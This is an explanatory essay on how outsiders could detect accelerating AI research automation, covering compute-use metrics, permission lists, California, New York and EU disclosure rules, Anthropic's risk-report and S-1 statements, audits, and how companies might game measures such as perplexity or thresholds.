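Chan and colleagues' most useful suggestion for tracking how a company divides its computing power is to compare how much its own agents use with how much its customers use. If both grow fourfold, the company is probably just getting bigger, but if its agents' use grows tenfold while its customers' use grows fourfold, it is moving towards automated research. Software could sort the work by tagging each job that staff submit to the computers. Outsiders can estimate the total computing power from spending, but not how it is divided.

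Chan and colleagues propose software that records how researchers spend their time. An AI would look at a researcher's screen and classify the activity, such as writing code, designing an experiment or reviewing AI's work. The results could help distinguish between two of the CSET workshop's models. In the expanding-pie model, hours that AI frees up move into new kinds of human work. In an explosion, hours spent directing and checking AI would rise at first, then fall along with the hours spent on other work, with no loss of output. Staff may well object to the software, and it would miss thinking done away from the computer.

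The efficiency metric tracks how much less computing a company needs each year to reach the same score. Needing half as much is a twofold gain. Of the 14 metrics, this one bears most directly on whether research is compounding, because quarterly figures would show whether gains are arriving faster. First, though, it doesn't track the best possible score, which could stay at 75% on a test while reaching 50% takes less computing every year. Second, the size of the gain can depend on the scale of the model, so a company that changed the scale of its measurements could report an acceleration that had not happened. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$.

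A permission list records which actions AI may take without a person's approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Companies that use research agents already have to make these decisions, so they would only need to write them down. Permission to start small experiments would be unsurprising on either trajectory, but permission to start the main training run would be surprising, because it would mean that the company trusted AI with its most expensive research decision. Practice can come to differ from the list, however. The list may require a manager's approval for an action, but a manager who approves 200 requests an hour is not reviewing them.

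### What the law requires

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing severe risks, including "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" (quoted in Chan et al.). Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of this risk, normally every three months. The act exempts these summaries from California's public-records law, so outsiders can't request them.

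New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office on the risks and safeguards of each such model they put on the European market. Toner and colleagues warn that the AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

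These rules concern the dangers of AI more than the speed of AI progress. A company could comply fully with SB 53 by describing its safeguards for research agents without reporting how much research the agents do. Toner and colleagues, writing before the New York amendments, concluded that the Californian and European rules did little to reveal progress in research automation.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes more general problems with how American and European rules treat internal use, including uncertainty about which internal systems the rules cover. SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic remains subject to the act if any of its models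 is above the threshold, but the act's duties for internal use concern frontier models, so the company could argue that they don't cover a very capable research agent trained with less computing.

Kwon and Casper also object to assessments made at a single point in time, because a company can keep changing an internal system afterward. It might assess a model in January, then give it new tools and run ten times as many copies by March. California's quarterly summaries reduce this problem, though a quarter is a long time if progress is accelerating. Regulators still depend on companies to tell them what exists, and may not know what to ask for.

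A stricter law alone might not fix this. Workshop participants who had worked in government told Toner and colleagues that AI companies were willing to share information informally. A legal duty could instead lead companies to route everything through their lawyers, and it could lock in questions that soon become outdated. Toner and colleagues suggest giving detailed figures to the government and more general ones to the public.

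Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could receive the most sensitive metrics in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an explosion. Suppose five equal-sized companies each give 10% of their computing to their own research agents, and one then raises its share to 60%. The industry average rises only to 20%, which looks like steady progress everywhere. Publishing the highest figure without the company's name would reveal the jump, although people in the industry might guess which company it was.

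### Two versions of one estimate

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a careful reader of public documents can miss. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it. One leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement is consistent with that figure but doesn't show how close the company was to its own threshold. If the true speed-up followed a bell curve centred on 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that it was above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so its own probability was presumably lower, but still too high for "not yet" to describe the position adequately. METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner,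 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

The need to keep methods secret can't justify the difference between the two versions, because a rival that learned the figure was 1.97 would know roughly how fast Anthropic was moving, but not how to move faster itself. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

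The next disclosures came in Anthropic's S-1. Zinner compares three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. This was the version in which it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had determined that it *had* met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

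The last statement doesn't contradict Anthropic's assessment, published a day earlier, that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. The policy sensibly counts expected acceleration, because a benchmark trend reflects research that is already finished. The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, so the determination implies that Anthropic expects its progress to keep speeding up.

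Outsiders can't check that expectation. Anthropic did not name the future models or say how large the acceleration would be or when it would happen, and it removed its forecasts, along with other material, from METR's separate assessment. Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed only the company's safety publications would have missed an important statement about the pace of AI that was publicly available in a securities filing.

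### What an audit adds

Audits differ in how much the auditor can see and how much readers can see afterwards. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part, but it removed nothing. METR saw much more for the assessment of acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The deeper audit therefore gave readers a better-informed verdict but less evidence to check it against. METR wrote, as quoted by Brinsa, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

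If a company can veto unfavourable reviews, readers see only the reviews it allowed and can't tell how many it blocked. There is no sign that Anthropic blocked any. Still, a company could remove the doubt by announcing each audit before it begins, so that readers would notice if no report followed.

Audits can also improve the public record. After METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it expected the company to revise the public version, and it published its original and updated reviews with the differences between them. METR (2026) also asked for more leading indicators, the kind of evidence Anthropic partly relied on for its determination in November.

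### Exaggeration and concealment

Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate automation. Toner and colleagues mention selective disclosure to attract investors, who may like the idea of a laboratory that improves itself. Chan and colleagues worry that a company will understate automation because it fears government intervention. To protect their reputations, individual researchers may also play down AI's part in a decision.

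A claim is weak evidence if a company would make it whether or not it were true. Suppose a company would announce a research speed-up 90% of the time if it had one, and would find some basis for the same announcement 60% of the time if it did not. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a 50% belief in the speed-up to 60%. If an auditor would confirm a real speed-up 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, the auditor's confirmation has a ratio of 8 and raises the same 50% belief to 89%.

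A securities filing falls somewhere between the two. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so companies word their filings carefully. But the risk of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's warning also suggested to investors that its research was going very well. The filing is more reliable than a blog post as evidence of what Anthropic believed, but not as evidence that the belief was correct.

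Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. OpenAI, for example, gained nothing with customers by admitting that security work had greatly delayed its research. Figures are also more informative when they are published on a fixed schedule. If a company reports AI's share of its research every quarter, readers can see a stall that the company could otherwise hide by publishing only favorable numbers.

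### When a measure becomes a limit

Turning a sign into a rule can change companies' incentives. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed pacing AI development by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. A company that wants to impress people would try to lower its perplexity, but a limit would give it a reason to keep perplexity high.

The easiest way to do that is to put the effort into reinforcement learning instead, as Kaplan warned, because it can make a model much better at research without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Perplexity would then level off while capabilities kept rising, and an outsider relying on perplexity could mistake an intelligence explosion for a slowdown.

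A company could also change the number without changing the model's ability at all. Perplexity is usually calculated per token, and companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 500 units. One cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200:

$$e^{500/250} = e^{2} \approx 7.4 \qquad\qquad e^{500/200} = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$$

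The second model looks much weaker only because its tokens are longer. Measuring the error per character would solve this. Other tricks are harder to prevent, such as excluding from the training data the kind of text used in the test. An auditor could counter that one by choosing the test text after training.

Perplexity can still help to separate the causes of an acceleration, as long as no important permission depends on it. The past figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published are more trustworthy than later ones would be under a limit, because the companies weren't trying to stay within one when they trained those models.

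Companies often write the thresholds they have to meet, so they can also change them. Chan and colleagues quote an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which compared the pace with "2018 – 2024 AI progress". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold among the changes since the previous report, and the policy now uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The choice of baseline could make a large difference. Capability scores rose by roughly 10 points a year before 2024, 15.5 a year before late 2025 and 28.8 a year since. The recent pace is about 2.9 times the pre-2024 pace but only 1.9 times the pace before late 2025. The comparison is rough because the pre-2024 figure comes from Epoch AI's index and the others from Anthropic's.

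Anthropic had a good reason to change its baseline. Reasoning models sped up the industry in 2024 with little help from AI, and under the older baseline that could have counted as a warning. But outsiders who know only whether a company has crossed its threshold can't tell whether the pace of research or the definition has changed. If companies also published the underlying pace, outsiders could apply any baseline they like.

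### Comparing the signs

The scores below are judgements based on the evidence for each sign. Lead time means how long before progress became very fast the sign would appear, and visibility means what people outside the companies can see now.

| Sign | Power to discriminate | Lead time | Visibility from outside | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark scores | Low: both camps expect records | High: ability comes before use | High: anyone can test released models | Low: companies can train for the test |
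| Results on open-ended research | High: success would remove a main obstacle to an explosion | Medium: the best evidence may come late | Medium: outsiders can test released models, at high cost | High: experts can set new questions each time |
| AI's share of code | Low: already near its maximum | High: it rose early | Medium: companies publish it, but few can check it | Low: padding the code raises it |
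| Share of research that AI leads | Medium: only fully autonomous work would be hard to explain under diffusion | Medium: it rises before full automation | Low: it rests on a company's own ratings | Low: staff can relabel tasks |
| Uplift reported by staff | Low: it need not make AI progress faster | Medium: staff notice help before new models appear | Low: companies choose which surveys to publish | Low: opinions are easy to sway |
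| Acceleration on a capability index | Medium: one doubling fits both accounts, but repeated doublings would not | Low: scores reflect finished research | Medium: the newest models are missing | Medium: many tests are harder to game than one |
| Gains in training efficiency | High: they could show whether progress compounds | Medium: a company sees them before release | Low: Anthropic redacted its estimates | Medium: the result depends on the scale chosen |
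| Computing used by a company's own agents | Medium: an explosion needs it, but so does a failed attempt at one | Medium: the company must commit the chips first | Low: it is highly sensitive | Medium: usage logs help, but categories can shift |
| Capital share of research spending | Low: ordinary growth also raises it | Medium: budgets change before results | Medium: published accounts may allow rough estimates | Medium: auditors check accounts, but companies can reclassify costs |
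| Gap between internal and released models | Low: safety checks and chip shortages also widen it | Medium: it could open early in an explosion | Low: companies rarely date internal use | Low: a minor release can appear to close it |
| Revenue and adoption | Low: a lag fits both accounts | Low: customers need time to adapt | High: surveys and filings are public | Medium: revenue is hard to fake, but survey answers depend on the wording |
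| Government fielding time | Low: it depends mostly on the institution | Low: use comes well after release | Medium: launch dates are public, but reliance is hard to see | Low: a launch can meet the target before anyone relies on the tool |
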